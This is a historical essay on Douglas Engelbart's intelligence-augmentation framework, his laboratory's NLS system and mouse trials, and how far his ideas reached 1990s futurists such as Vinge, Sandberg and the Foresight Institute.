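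The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added a "Neo-Whorfian hypothesis" that the means by which people manipulate symbols outside their heads affect both the development of their language and their capacity for intellectual work. If both hypotheses are true, a new writing tool changes thought by changing both what people can do with symbols and the language in which they think.

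Engelbart tested the idea by tying a pencil to a brick and comparing writing with it to typing and ordinary handwriting. The brick made writing slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. Writing a passage twice tired the hand and arm. He then imagined a civilisation that had never had a handier tool. He reasoned that it would keep fewer records and that its people would be less willing to attempt long calculations or careful written arguments. Its symbols would probably need fewer strokes, and its concepts would be different too.

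The experiment established only the first step, that a clumsy tool slows writing, and the later steps were conjecture. A test of the hypothesis would have to follow people long enough to see whether their concepts changed, and would have to separate the tool's effect from those of schooling and wealth. Engelbart assumed the hypothesis was true for the sake of discussion and did not claim to have proved it.

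Engelbart also considered the objection that if people often need a concept that is hard to express, they will presumably change their language to make it easier. He answered that a language influences its own development, and that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than the world its speakers lived in. He therefore thought it unlikely that English was the best possible language for solving problems. His example leaves out mathematical and chemical notation, which specialists have changed a great deal since Shakespeare's time. But they changed it deliberately to make certain kinds of thinking easier, as Engelbart wanted to do on a larger scale.

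His programme did not depend on the strong form of the hypothesis. Even if tools do not change deeper habits of thought, a person who can rearrange an argument in seconds may examine more versions of it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the revised version of his framework, Engelbart (1963) told readers to treat the whole scheme as tentative and not as a detailed prediction.

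### Intelligence amplification in Engelbart's sense

Engelbart at first rejected the term "intelligence amplifier" because it suggested making people more intelligent. He thought the only hope was a better match between existing human intelligence and the problems it faced. He accepted the term after considering where the intelligence in a complex system comes from.

Engelbart concluded that when a computer does a sophisticated job, its intelligence depends on how the layers of the system are organised and is not in any one layer. He imagined searching the computer for an intelligent part. A programmer could break the job down into statements in a language such as ALGOL, and then into the machine's basic commands. An engineer could explain those commands in terms of registers and adders, then logic circuits, then transistors and resistors. Below that are physical processes that nobody designed.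 Engelbart used the word "synergism" for parts acting together to produce a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, and he believed that human intelligence arises from nerve cells in the same way.

Tools, language and methods then add layers on top of the natural ones. The person's native intelligence stays the same, but the complete H-LAM/T system shows more intelligence than the person could without help. Engelbart therefore considered "intelligence amplification" an accurate description of his goal. He wrote that people had been developing "artificial intelligence" in this sense for centuries.

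Engelbart credited Ashby with the term "intelligence amplification" and listed two of his works, but his explanation doesn't use Ashby's mechanism, in which a machine tries possibilities from a random source until it reaches a stable state. Both men thought people could go beyond their natural limits without being born more intelligent. But in Ashby's design the machine finds the answer and stops, while Engelbart assumed that a person would make the key decision and that everything the system did beforehand would help that person reach it.

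Ashby's account has the advantage of including a measure, though an imperfect one. Engelbart gave no unit for amplified intelligence and no way to calculate how much a particular arrangement would add. His term "synergism" names the extra effect but does not explain why some arrangements produce it and others only add work. He acknowledged that no existing theory could evaluate the whole system and said that improving it would require experiments.

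### Bootstrapping

Engelbart expected improvements to feed back into one another. Better ways of handling symbols would help a person form better concepts, which would help him devise still better ways of handling symbols. He wrote that most people who first considered computer aids pictured only one round of improvement. He designed his research programme to use the same kind of feedback loop, and in describing it he wrote of a group lifting itself by its bootstraps.

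Engelbart recommended computer programmers as the first people to augment. They often worked alone on large, realistic problems, which simplified the experiments. Their material was already in a precise form that a computer could process. Their success was also relatively easy to judge, because a program either works or doesn't. They already used computers, so the new equipment would seem less strange than it would to other professionals.

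His most important reason was that the research itself needed a great deal of programming, so a better way to write programs would let the team write its next research tools more quickly. He proposed having four to six people improve their own programming, and telling them to become good at "the kind that you find you have to do in your research". They would begin with simple tools for composing and changing text, then use those to build more advanced ones until they had a system that supported programming as a whole.

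Engelbart had earlier favoured a more formal approach, with trained subjects, controlled experiments and careful records. By 1962 he preferred "a quick and rough scaffolding". A team that worked quickly would discover which of its early ideas were mistaken before spending years perfecting them. He thought any worthwhile gain would be obvious without sophisticated measurements, because the programmers would finish working programs or find faults sooner. If no gain was obvious after a year or so, the team should use more scientific methods.

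That plan was a sensible way to find useful tools but a poor way to prove that they worked. Programmers who practise the same kind of task for a year will improve anyway. Members of a small, enthusiastic team also have reason to think well of tools they invented. Without a comparison group, it would be difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from the tools.

Engelbart wanted to divide the work once the first team had succeeded. One group would keep making tools for the researchers, including itself. Another would turn the results into practical systems for people outside the laboratory, again starting with programmers. He also planned a general-purpose system called CAUG-I, pronounced "cog-one". It would include a basic kit for solving problems and a second kit for making new tools, so that users in any profession could adapt it to their own work.

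Engelbart did not estimate how large the gain from each round would be. The 2008 dispute centered on whether such gains compound. He also wrote that, by the time the tools were ready, the most critical problem of all might be getting people to accept them and apply them to society's most critical problems.

### The person's role

In a long fictional part of the report, a friendly researcher named Joe demonstrates a system several years in the future, with two display screens, a light pen for each hand and a set of keys on either side. Joe can enter about 180 words a minute, because pressing several keys at once can produce a common word or ending. He says three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart invented these figures to convey his hopes for such a system.

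In one scene, Joe wants a name and a definition for a new category. He starts the process, and the computer takes what he calls "the executive seat". It displays statements and questions, and Joe answers some of them by marking a point on a line between two adjectives. After little more than a minute, it gives him two names, a way to remember the new one, a list of similar categories and a definition in a special language. Joe doesn't have to know the rules behind the analysis. He can examine the definition and try to improve it, but he says the results are usually hard to better.

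Elsewhere in the report, Engelbart listed the human's roles in the system, including policy maker, goal setter, supervisor, clerk, janitor and proprietor, "or at least a major stockholder". Joe's demonstration shows how a person could keep some of these roles while the computer takes on others. He still decides that he wants a category and what it is for, but the computer directs the steps and does analysis he does not follow. Engelbart also expected the computer's internal version of an argument to be almost incomprehensible to a person except in very small pieces. The user would see only the views the computer prepared for him. Engelbart regarded this as a source of power, since the user could ask for whatever view suited his immediate need.

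### How far the person changes

The H-LAM/T system includes a human being, so redesigning it also means changing that person, most obviously through training. Engelbart also wanted people to learn new concepts that would alter what he called their "mental structure", the organisation of images, associations and ideas that lets someone understand a situation and act on it. He did not know whether such a structure grows like a garden, develops through practice like a basketball team, or is assembled piece by piece like a machine. He thought researchers could proceed without knowing, just as schools change what pupils understand without a complete theory of learning.

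Engelbart argued that people use memory, intelligence and the ability to perceive patterns in so many processes that a small improvement in any of them would affect the whole system. The most effective systems would therefore require people to develop these abilities as fully as possible, through training, "special mental tricks", better language and new methods. He was also concerned about unconscious processes, because clinical psychology suggested that people often act irrationally and then find reasons for what they did. Researchers might have to work around this problem at first and solve it only after they had become more effective thinkers.

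Engelbart called a human capability "basic" if the researchers could not usefully change it. How far a finger can extend is basic, for example, but its speed and strength usually are not, because practice can improve them. What counts as basic therefore depends partly on what the researchers are willing to do. He wrote that researchers on some projects might rule out extensive retraining or undignified behaviour, while those on others might allow years of special training, very expensive equipment or "special drugs".

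Engelbart mentioned drugs only briefly and did not recommend them, but he treated their use as a choice for each project and gave no reason in principle to exclude them. Someone willing to alter the brain directly could keep his framework and class more human abilities as changeable.

Engelbart stated that intelligence amplification did not imply trying to raise native intelligence. He reprinted Bush's speculation about electrical connections to the nervous system, but his comments on Bush's article concentrated on the memex and its trails. In explaining why he used note cards, he observed that with a more powerful mind he could have put his feet up, closed his eyes and kept everything in memory. He expected that he would always want to work on problems with too many parts to hold in his head, no matter how people trained their minds.

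## What Engelbart's laboratory built and measured

In his experiment with a pencil tied to a brick, Engelbart timed one sentence of seven words: "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Method | Seconds | Time compared with ordinary handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 | 1 |
| Pencil and brick, large letters | 42 | 2.1 |
| Pencil and brick | 65 | 3.25 |

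Engelbart did not report how many people he tested or how many trials they did. Attaching a brick to the pencil slowed handwriting by a factor of about three, and a typewriter sped it up by nearly as much. If slow writing would have held back a civilisation, as Engelbart supposed, then typewriters should have advanced one by a similar amount, but he offered no evidence that they had. People may spend much more time deciding what to write than forming the letters.

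The brick mainly served to explain an idea. The hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson (1974) pointed out in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines* that Engelbart could not yet demonstrate augmentation itself. Engelbart also presented the brick, in his project history *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, as a counterexample for people who doubted that working faster could make a significant difference.

### The pointing-device trials

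Engelbart expected people to spend hours a day selecting words and lines on a screen, so he wanted a quick and comfortable way to do it. In 1964 and 1965 his group compared several devices at its only workstation. *Computer-Aided Display Control* (Engelbart, English and Huddart, 1965) reported the work to NASA, and William English, Engelbart and M. L. Berman published a shorter account in 1967.

The user pointed a light pen directly at a character on the screen. The other devices moved a marker that the group called the "bug". SRI had developed the mouse for this research. It was a wooden box, 2 by 3 by 4 inches, with two wheels at right angles underneath. Moving it about five inches took the bug from one edge of the screen to the other. The Grafacon, a commercial device for tracing curves, had a knob on an arm that pivoted and extended. The joystick could control either the bug's position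 or its speed. The group also built a lever that the user pushed sideways or up and down with one knee.

Each trial began when a pattern of x's appeared at a random place on the screen. In "character" trials, the target was the middle x of nine. In "word" trials, there were nine groups of five x's, and any x in the middle group counted as the target. The subject struck the space bar with the right hand, moved that hand to the device, guided the bug to the target and pressed a switch. Starting at the keyboard made the task more realistic, because real users would usually have been typing beforehand. It also let the computer separate "access time", which the subject spent reaching for the device, from "motion time", which ran from the bug's first movement to the correct selection.

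Eight subjects already knew the system. They practised with a device for about two minutes, selected 32 targets of each kind and went on to the next device. They then went through the devices again in reverse order, so each person made 128 selections per device. Three other subjects had never used the system or the devices. They had no practice period and made 80 single-character selections with each device. Everyone used the devices in a different order.

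The group also calculated times with a penalty for errors. A user who selected the wrong word would have to cancel the command, which would take about as long as striking the space bar, or roughly 30 percent of the total time. For an average time T and an error rate e, the adjusted time was therefore T(1 + 0.3e). One error in every ten selections would add 3 percent.

The authors published the times and error rates as bar charts and stated their conclusions as rankings.

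| Device | Experienced subjects | Inexperienced subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Fastest and most accurate | Slower than the light pen and knee control |
| Light pen | Slower and less accurate than the mouse | Faster than the mouse |
| Knee control | Slower and less accurate than the mouse and light pen, in a few extra checks | Fastest |
| Grafacon | Slower and less accurate than the mouse | Generally behind the mouse, light pen and knee control |
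| Joystick | Slowest and least accurate | Slowest and least accurate |

The knee control did well with beginners mainly because they did not have to reach for it. When the group subtracted access time from the other devices' results, the knee control's advantage disappeared. The light pen suited beginners because people already know how to point at things, but many subjects found holding it in the air tiring. The mouse took some practice but caused little fatigue.

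Three people are too few to show how beginners in general would perform. The experienced group was larger, but some of its members had used the devices often. The results also depended partly on how well each device was made. Pressing the switch on the Grafacon or the joystick tended to move the bug off its target. The joystick also magnified hand movements about twice as much as the mouse did. The light pen had a clumsy holder, and some targets were so bright that it picked up the neighbouring character. Engelbart and his co-authors therefore applied their results only to the devices they had tested. They could not tell whether the best possible mouse would beat the best possible joystick.

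Later accounts were less careful. Engelbart and English (1968), in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect*, wrote only that experiments had shown the mouse to be better than a light pen or a joystick. In his history, Engelbart recalled that the mouse had consistently beaten the other devices, and did not mention the beginners. As further evidence, he said that the staff had left the other devices attached to the workstation for some months and everyone had chosen the mouse.

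Later tests at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) confirmed that the mouse was quick. In *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, Card, English and Burr (1978) found that it was the fastest of four devices for selecting text and had the lowest error rates. Its positioning time varied according to Fitts's law, under which pointing takes longer as the target becomes smaller or farther away. The time increased at about the same rate as in other hand-eye tasks, which suggests that the mouse itself added little delay. In the 1967 trials, by contrast, distance had not significantly affected motion time. Engelbart's group thought this was because subjects crossed the screen quickly and spent most of their time reaching for the device and settling on the target.

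Engelbart's group tried stranger devices less formally. One moved the cursor when the user nodded or turned his head. In a 1984 message reprinted in *Doug Engelbart Discusses Mouse Alternatives*, Engelbart described a foot mouse that worked but was hard to control and cramped his leg.

The 1967 paper drew the general conclusion that beginners' preferences were a poor guide to a device's value. The laboratory applied the same principle to its five-key handset, which the user played with one hand in chords, like a piano. The chords for the letters were the binary numbers from 1 to 26. In the early 1960s another SRI project used the handset to test whether a computer could help people learn a physical skill. Engelbart recalled that everyone learned the chords so fast that the experimenters could not tell who had had the computer's help. Engelbart and English estimated that useful skill took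 about five hours of practice. They acknowledged that typing this way was slower than typing with two hands on a keyboard, but believed it saved time when the other hand was on the mouse, because the user could give commands and enter short words without taking either hand off its device.

### Working with NLS

By the end of 1968 the laboratory had twelve consoles sharing one computer, ten of them normally in staff offices. Large computer displays were expensive, so the group used five-inch tubes, pointed a television camera at each and sent the picture to an ordinary monitor at the user's desk. This equipment cost about $5,500 per workstation, not counting the computer or the machinery that generated the images. Users preferred the picture reversed, with black text on a light background.

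To delete a word, the user typed D and W, pointed to any character in the word with the mouse and pressed a key to confirm. The computer underlined the selected characters so the user could check them. The user could move, copy or replace anything from a character to a whole section in the same way.

Every file was an outline of numbered "statements", each a heading, a sentence or a paragraph. Statement 3E4, for example, was the fourth item under 3E. Users could jump to a statement by typing its number, or by pointing to a mention of the number in another document. They could also name a statement, and the name would still lead to it after they rearranged the outline and its number changed.

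Three settings controlled what appeared on the screen. Users could limit the number of outline levels or the number of lines from each statement, or show only statements with particular contents, such as those in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation". They could reduce a long report to its main headings, find the relevant part and bring back the full text. According to Engelbart and English, a skilled user might change the settings several times in as many seconds. Users could also keep chosen statements at the top of the screen while they looked through the rest of the file below.

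This was much closer to Engelbart's 1962 hopes than a faster typewriter would have been, because readers could rearrange a document as easily as its author could. By 1967 the staff had spent two years writing all of their proposals and reports, and most of their internal memos, on an earlier version of the system. Engelbart and English reported that people usually disliked the numbered text at first but later preferred it to normal print.

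From about 1970 the group also had electronic mail and a permanent archive called the Journal. Engelbart expected people to record too little if given a choice, so he ruled that the archive would keep every item. He recalled that one person could never bring himself to enter a memo, and that another objected so strongly that he may have left sooner because of it. After a year or so nearly everyone used the Journal routinely. By the mid-1980s it held more than 100,000 items.

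The staff's daily use of NLS over many years is good evidence that it worked and that they found it worth the trouble. But their employer expected them to use it, and their work consisted largely of programming and writing about NLS. People in other occupations might have gained less.

### Better tools and better thinking

The laboratory's stated aims went well beyond editing. In *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967), Engelbart, English and Rulifson told NASA that the programme was exploring the value of computer aids to human intellectual capability. In a later report to the Air Force, *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques*, Engelbart, English and Evans described their subject as the "direct augmentation of human intellectual effectiveness".

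The group appears never to have measured whether people solved problems better with NLS. Its formal trials measured how quickly and accurately people selected items on a screen, and the handset experiment concerned how quickly they learned a skill. Engelbart described both in his history but reported no test of problem solving. Engelbart and English called their approach "strongly empirical", meaning that the researchers used the system themselves and kept improving it. The researchers had no comparison group working on similar problems without it.

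One episode came closer to a test of productivity. Around 1970 the laboratory had to move NLS to a new computer. Its programmers wrote the new code on the old machine and sent it over a network to a computer at the University of Utah for testing. Engelbart thought they finished in a remarkably short time and partly credited NLS. But the network also helped, the programmers had built the original system, and he gave no estimate of how long the job would have taken with ordinary methods.

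The 1967 paper had set a higher standard. It argued that a pointing device mattered only as a component of larger processes, and that its designers should measure its value by the improvement in "higher-level performance". Nobody in the group seems to have measured this. It would have been difficult, since Engelbart believed that people needed new methods and long practice before they could benefit fully from new tools. A short trial with newcomers would therefore have understated the gain, and a long one would have needed a comparison group as trained and enthusiastic as his own staff. The same belief made his claim hard to refute, because he could always attribute a disappointing result to immature methods.

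NLS may still have helped its users think, for the reasons Engelbart had given in 1962. But the size of any such benefit is unknown, and the pointing trials cannot be used to estimate it, because halving the time needed to select a word saves little if the user then spends ten minutes deciding what to do with it.

### The demonstration of December 1968

By 1968 a few people had visited the laboratory, but it was attracting less interest than Engelbart had expected. He applied for a special session at the Fall Joint Computer Conference in San Francisco. On 9 December he sat at a console on the stage while a projector showed his display on a 20-foot screen.

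The computer stayed at SRI, about 30 miles away. A telephone connection carried the signals from Engelbart's mouse, handset and keyboard, and two leased microwave links brought back the pictures. At the back of the hall, English chose among four video images, combined them and directed the staff at SRI over an intercom. About 17 people took part. The project paid for this with research money, and Engelbart said his contacts at ARPA and NASA effectively asked not to know about it.

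During the 90-minute demonstration, Engelbart made a shopping list, sorted it into categories and showed how the mouse and handset worked together. Speaking from SRI, Jeff Rulifson explained the software while his face appeared behind the program text. Engelbart's colleague Bill Paxton appeared in a corner of the screen, and the two took turns controlling the same display. They used NLS without adding special features for the demonstration.

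SRI's *The computer mouse and interactive computing* lists multiple windows among the features demonstrated at the 1968 conference, but Engelbart wrote that the group began designing windows for NLS after the conference. The accounts may differ because users could already keep statements at the top of the screen in 1968, and the video equipment could split the picture.

The demonstration showed that the functions worked together and that practised users could operate them quickly. It was a prepared performance by the system's builders, so it provided no evidence about how other people would manage. It did help the laboratory recruit Charles Irby, an engineer in the audience who was "completely blown away" and approached English afterwards. When SRI's personnel department told Irby there were no openings, he refused to leave until English came to see him, and he stayed at SRI for seven years.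 Engelbart had expected the whole world to start talking about augmentation after the demonstration, and was disappointed.

### The end of the laboratory

The programme had nearly failed at the start. Its first year, spent working through a computer in Santa Monica, was unproductive, and ARPA could not then offer enough to pay for both a small staff and a computer. Robert Taylor, then at NASA, unexpectedly found additional money. The Air Force's Rome Air Development Center also became a sponsor and eventually managed the contracts for all three agencies. NASA's support ended by 1969, while ARPA and Rome continued until 1977. The staff grew from about 18 in 1969 to about 45 in 1976.

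As the laboratory grew, it did more work for outsiders. In 1967 ARPA announced plans to connect its research computers in a network, the ARPANET, and Engelbart volunteered to run its information centre. He hoped the network's researchers would become a community that developed and tested new ways of collaborating. But the ARPANET grew so fast that the centre had to cut back the services he had planned. The laboratory also began providing NLS to Defense Department customers over the network. The staff gave up their own fast displays for the slower remote service so that they would use NLS as customers did. From 1974 sponsors increasingly paid for applications that other organisations had specified, and Engelbart's own research programme almost stopped.

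NLS had a reputation for being hard to learn, but Engelbart rejected the complaint. He compared systems that were "easy to learn and natural to use" to tricycles, and argued that it was worth spending a few hours learning to balance on a bicycle in order to go farther. That argument is reasonable for someone who will spend years at a screen, but weaker for an occasional user. The five hours of practice also applied only to the handset, and Engelbart gave no comparable figure for the commands, the addresses and the codes that controlled the view. He admitted that customers preferred systems that looked easy.

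The laboratory's tools spread partly because the people who had built them left. English, Irby, Rulifson, Paxton and Bill Duval moved to Xerox PARC in the 1970s, where they worked on a personal workstation based on many of the same ideas. *Designing Interactions*, a history of interface design, describes NLS as the foundation of PARC's Alto, the first computer with a graphical user interface. Bob Belleville, who had developed graphics software for NLS, also went to Xerox and later managed the Apple Macintosh project.

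Engelbart admitted that he had never understood exactly why the laboratory collapsed. He thought his staff, sponsors, customers and SRI's managers had expected different things from it. SRI usually housed small groups that formed and broke up around individual contracts, whereas he wanted to develop one expensive system for decades. In his gloomier moments he blamed himself, since he did not think he could blame a market for not being ready. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, also treated the workshop as a failure. Bardini had written an earlier book about the group. Bernstein (2024), in *Bootstrapping*, was uneasy that this book drew much of its evidence from a novel about real people, though he noted that the group's extensive electronic records supported it.

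In 1977 SRI transferred the system and a small core of staff to Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare renamed NLS "AUGMENT" and marketed it for office automation. Engelbart compared this to bringing in a bulldozer to help people work in their back yards. The aerospace company McDonnell Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984. Engelbart was more hopeful there because McDonnell Douglas's large engineering projects involved so much complicated documentation.

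In the late 1980s Engelbart started the Bootstrap Institute, named after his bootstrapping strategy. He no longer had a large laboratory, and he turned to persuading organisations to improve how they improved themselves. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Events*, he and his daughter Christina ran management seminars from 1990 to 1998, mostly in and around Stanford but also in Washington and Tokyo.

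## How the 1960s ideas reached the 1990s futurists

When Vinge presented his essay on the singularity in March 1993, Engelbart was 68 and running seminars for managers around Stanford. Anyone interested in amplifying intelligence could have written to him or gone to hear him speak. But Vinge did not cite him, and neither did Sandberg when he surveyed the subject for the Extropy Institute a few years later. Most of the recorded contacts between Engelbart and the futurists date from 1997 or later.

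The links between the two groups vary in strength. A documented link is supported by a citation or a record that two people met or worked together. In an indirect link, an idea passes through another person, or through a product whose users may not know who designed it. A resemblance is a similarity between two ideas with no record connecting them.

### Vinge's sources

Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* ends with an annotated list of 30 sources. Nine are works of fiction, including two of his own. The list omits Licklider, Engelbart, and Ashby, who had published his design for an "intelligence-amplifier" 37 years earlier. In the part of the essay on intelligence amplification, Vinge cites seven works: two books about the origin and evolution of life, three works of fiction, a report by the computer artist Karl Sims, and an engineering paper on electrodes that record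 from nerves.

Vinge seems to have taken the idea of a computer-enhanced mind from science fiction, a source independent of SRI. He called direct links between brains and computers a long-time dream of science fiction, and cited Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" and his own "Bookworm, Run!" In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005) described Anderson's story as the earliest he knew of about amplifying intelligence by connecting a brain to a computer. It appeared in March 1962, seven months before Engelbart finished his report. "Bookworm, Run!", whose hero is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence, appeared in March 1966, more than two years before Engelbart's team demonstrated NLS in San Francisco.

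Vinge may have read Engelbart or Licklider even though their names are missing. In one of his 30 entries, he asks for help finding a source. He wanted to credit Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had proposed it. He had remembered that idea for some 25 years without its source, and he may have remembered "symbiosis" in the same way.

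Another remark by Vinge suggests that he did not have Engelbart in mind. He wrote that intelligence amplification was advancing naturally and that in most cases its developers did not recognise it for what it was. Engelbart had recognised it in 1962 and had accepted the same name for it, so Vinge would have had good reason to mention Engelbart's report if he knew it. The evidence is slight, because Vinge wrote "in most cases" and may have left out Engelbart as an exception.

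In his 2005 notes, Vinge presented intelligence amplification as a possible radical endpoint of research on human–computer interfaces, a field Engelbart had helped to start. He cited Anderson's story and three of his own as sources for the idea.

Vinge proposed using local networks to make teams more effective than their members, and noted that software for this, called "groupware", was already a popular commercial product. He also wanted groups to share databases more conveniently than ordinary committees could. Engelbart's staff worked this way around 1970, and several of them took that experience to Xerox. Vinge is therefore linked to the tools in Engelbart's NLS indirectly, through the computers he used and wrote about. His proposals also resemble Engelbart's theory that tools, language, methods and training form one system, but the resemblance is the only connection.

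### Good as a second ancestor

Good's influence on Vinge, by contrast, is documented. Vinge quoted two passages from Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" and wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway. The first passage describes the intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Good called the first of these machines "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

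Engelbart's bootstrapping, described three years before Good's loop, is similar to it. Engelbart's programmers take part in every round because they are the ones who become more capable, but in the passages from Good that Vinge quoted, people are needed only for the first machine and for setting the condition that it be docile. Vinge took the loop from Good and argued that it could also begin with people whose interfaces had made them superhuman. His result looks like Engelbart's bootstrapping with a much larger gain from each round, but the documents connect it to Good.

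Like Good, Licklider expected machines to outdo people. He conceded this in 1960 and treated the "interim" before it happened as the time for partnership. No record shows that Vinge had Licklider's interim in mind, and he could have reached the same view from Good alone.

### Sandberg's sources

*Amplifying Cognition* is a talk Sandberg gave at the invitation of Max More, probably in 1997, the date of its latest references. About half of its 44 references concern the effects of drugs and nutrients on memory or attention, from caffeine and nicotine to choline in the diet of pregnant rats. For computers, Sandberg relied mainly on recent work, and Engelbart and Licklider do not appear. He cited the wearable computers of MIT's Media Laboratory, a program called the Remembrance Agent that suggested documents related to whatever its user was typing, and Mark Weiser's plan at Xerox PARC to fill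 the environment with small computers.

Some of Sandberg's examples are very close to Engelbart's. He described cut and paste, by then a feature of almost every program, as a powerful tool for amplifying memory. He then imagined extending it to paper, with a small camera in the user's clothing that would read a passage from a printed book and store it for later. In 1962 Engelbart had imagined a writing machine with a stylus that read a line of print so the machine could retype it. The wearable computers Sandberg discussed also had chord keyboards, like the handset Engelbart's staff had used.

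Sandberg probably did not get the idea for the camera from Engelbart's stylus. He knew cut and paste as an ordinary, uncredited function of his software, and extending it to printed text is a natural next step. His references to Xerox are another indirect link, since Engelbart's former staff had moved to PARC in the 1970s. But that was some twenty years earlier, and other people wrote the Xerox papers he cited.

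*Information Management*, a page of links for transhumanist readers on Sandberg's website, describes managing information as the first step towards true intelligence amplification. It has sections on interfaces, wearable computers, hypertext and software agents, with links to papers by Clemmensen and the Foresight Institute, but it doesn't mention Engelbart or Licklider. Sandberg wrote there that a good interface creates "a symbiosis between tool and user". He did not attribute the word "symbiosis" to anyone, which suggests that it was in common use by the late 1990s. Vinge's use of it in 1993 is therefore weaker evidence of Licklider's influence.

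One of Sandberg's 44 references, a paper on hypertext by the engineer Eric Drexler, leads back towards the 1960s. Sandberg did not discuss it in the talk.

### The hypertext route

Hypertext is text with links that a reader can follow from one document to another. Engelbart's laboratory at SRI built a working hypertext system, but Ted Nelson, who started a project called Xanadu in 1960, coined the name. According to Engelbart's institute, the SRI group knew nothing of Nelson's work when he began. *The Curse of Xanadu*, a 1995 magazine article, describes Xanadu as a global hypertext publishing system that was still unfinished after more than thirty years.

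Engelbart and Nelson became friends. In a 2000 lecture, *Bootstrapping in your organization and community*, Engelbart said that they had met 33 years earlier and that Nelson had once talked him into playing his father in a film. Nelson had written about Engelbart in *Computer Lib/Dream Machines*, which Microsoft Press reissued in 1987, so people who came to hypertext through Nelson could easily have learned about Engelbart.

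Drexler was best known for *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, by which he meant building things with atomic precision. Xanadu's bibliography includes eleven pages of that book and the paper that Sandberg listed, "Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge", which Drexler had first submitted to a hypertext conference in 1987. Vinge also cited *Engines of Creation* for its account of how far technology might go and its proposal to confine superhuman machines, but he did not mention its pages on hypertext.

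Documents therefore connect Engelbart to Nelson, Nelson's project to Drexler, and Drexler to Sandberg. They are the best evidence that the 1990s ideas descended from those of the 1960s, but they don't show that any particular idea passed from Engelbart to Sandberg. Nelson had begun independently, so a reader of Drexler might have picked up Nelson's ideas about linking but none of Engelbart's about training and method. Sandberg traced the mental techniques he discussed alongside computers to the medieval art of memory, so they aren't clear evidence of Engelbart's influence.

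Barnet and Tofts note that histories of hypertext routinely run through Bush, Nelson and Engelbart, and they chose not to write another linear account in which each one's work leads to the next. A familiar sequence of names can make influence seem better established than it is.

### Foresight's web enhancement project

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, took hypertext further than any other futurist group. Its web enhancement project aimed to let readers of a web page see who had linked to it and what those people thought of it, which the World Wide Web did not allow.

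Tanya Jones, a member of Foresight's staff, described the institute's software in *Foresight web enhancement*. The main program, Ka-Ping Yee's CritLink, let readers attach comments to a single word or paragraph of a web page without the author's permission. The reader typed "crit.org" in front of a page's address. CritLink then fetched the page, looked in its database for other people's comments on it, and marked each one with a small triangle. The triangle's colour showed whether the writer was commenting, asking a question, supporting the text or raising an issue.

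If the author later corrected the passage, the comment moved to the bottom of the page. Nobody could delete it, though changing the page's address would disconnect it from the page. Terry Stanley's CritMap drew a diagram of the links into and out of a page, and Peter McCluskey's CritMail turned e-mail archives into web pages, with links from quoted passages to the original messages.

Foresight used the software to revise a document on nanotechnology policy. Team members marked up successive drafts until they all agreed, then invited comments from the wider community. They also annotated an April 1996 *Scientific American* article on nanotechnology. Many of them objected to the article, including some it quoted. Jones said this had helped show where the community agreed and disagreed.

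The results were modest. When half a dozen people commented on the same paragraph, the triangles stretched across the screen and readers had trouble finding the comment they wanted. Jones had found that the system worked much better for a single document than for a large body of material. When an audience member asked what would make a discussion converge, she replied that some never would, and that the tool could not help if no information would change a person's mind. Foresight had no comparison with ordinary e-mail, so its experience shows that a motivated group could use the software, but not that the software improved the group's decisions.

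Foresight built such tools for much the same reason that Engelbart had chosen his career. Both feared that problems were outgrowing people's ability to cope. Jones said that technology was accelerating and that people would be left behind unless they found new ways to deal with it. When Engelbart received the National Medal of Technology, the Foresight Institute (2000) argued that better tools would lead to better collaboration, then to better decisions and better chances of managing nanotechnology well, "which is why Doug is an advisor to Foresight".

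Engelbart was thus a documented part of Foresight's thinking by 2000, but it is less clear whether he was from the start. Jones described the project's aim as realising key parts of the hypertext vision of Engelbart, Nelson and Drexler, and also called it "the Xanadu vision". She was speaking as Engelbart's guest, so she had reason to put him first. CritLink's features resemble both Engelbart's system and Xanadu. Engelbart's staff could link to any paragraph, and entries in their Journal were permanent, but commenting on other people's publications was also a central purpose of Xanadu.

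### Meetings in 1998 and 2000

On 9 December 1998, thirty years to the day after the San Francisco demonstration, Stanford University's libraries and the Institute for the Future held a symposium called "Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution". Müller-Prove's outline of the recordings, which has the same title, lists Drexler on a panel with the journalist John Markoff and researchers from IBM and Xerox PARC. Nelson gave a talk, and Engelbart discussed his current work with Jeff Rulifson, who had explained the NLS software in 1968.

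At the event, Drexler argued for hypertext that let readers respond to what they read. Chalmers reported him as saying that the evolution of knowledge drives progress, and that the web had only "the half that lets everyone speak". Without links from a page back to its critics, readers could not attach objections to bad ideas and so discredit them. Engelbart said at the same event that new technologies were arriving faster and faster but changes in how people think were not speeding up enough, which he considered a real danger to society.

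The two men agreed that societies needed better ways to think together. Marc Andreessen, the founder of Netscape, was also on the programme but was less hopeful. He questioned whether it was right to trust technology to solve social problems on its own. He thought the tools were neutral and that people were beginning to use the net for both good and evil. His objection also applies to Foresight's plan, because a group designing something dangerous could use CritLink to improve its drafts.

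The symposium led to a longer series, a colloquium that Engelbart ran at Stanford in the winter of 2000. He hoped it would start new work as well as celebrate the old. He wanted volunteers to build an "open hyperdocument system", in which people could link, view and edit one another's documents regardless of which company's software they used. Jones spoke at the fourth session and also volunteered on the system's planning team. She said that Foresight hoped to develop its next software with Engelbart.

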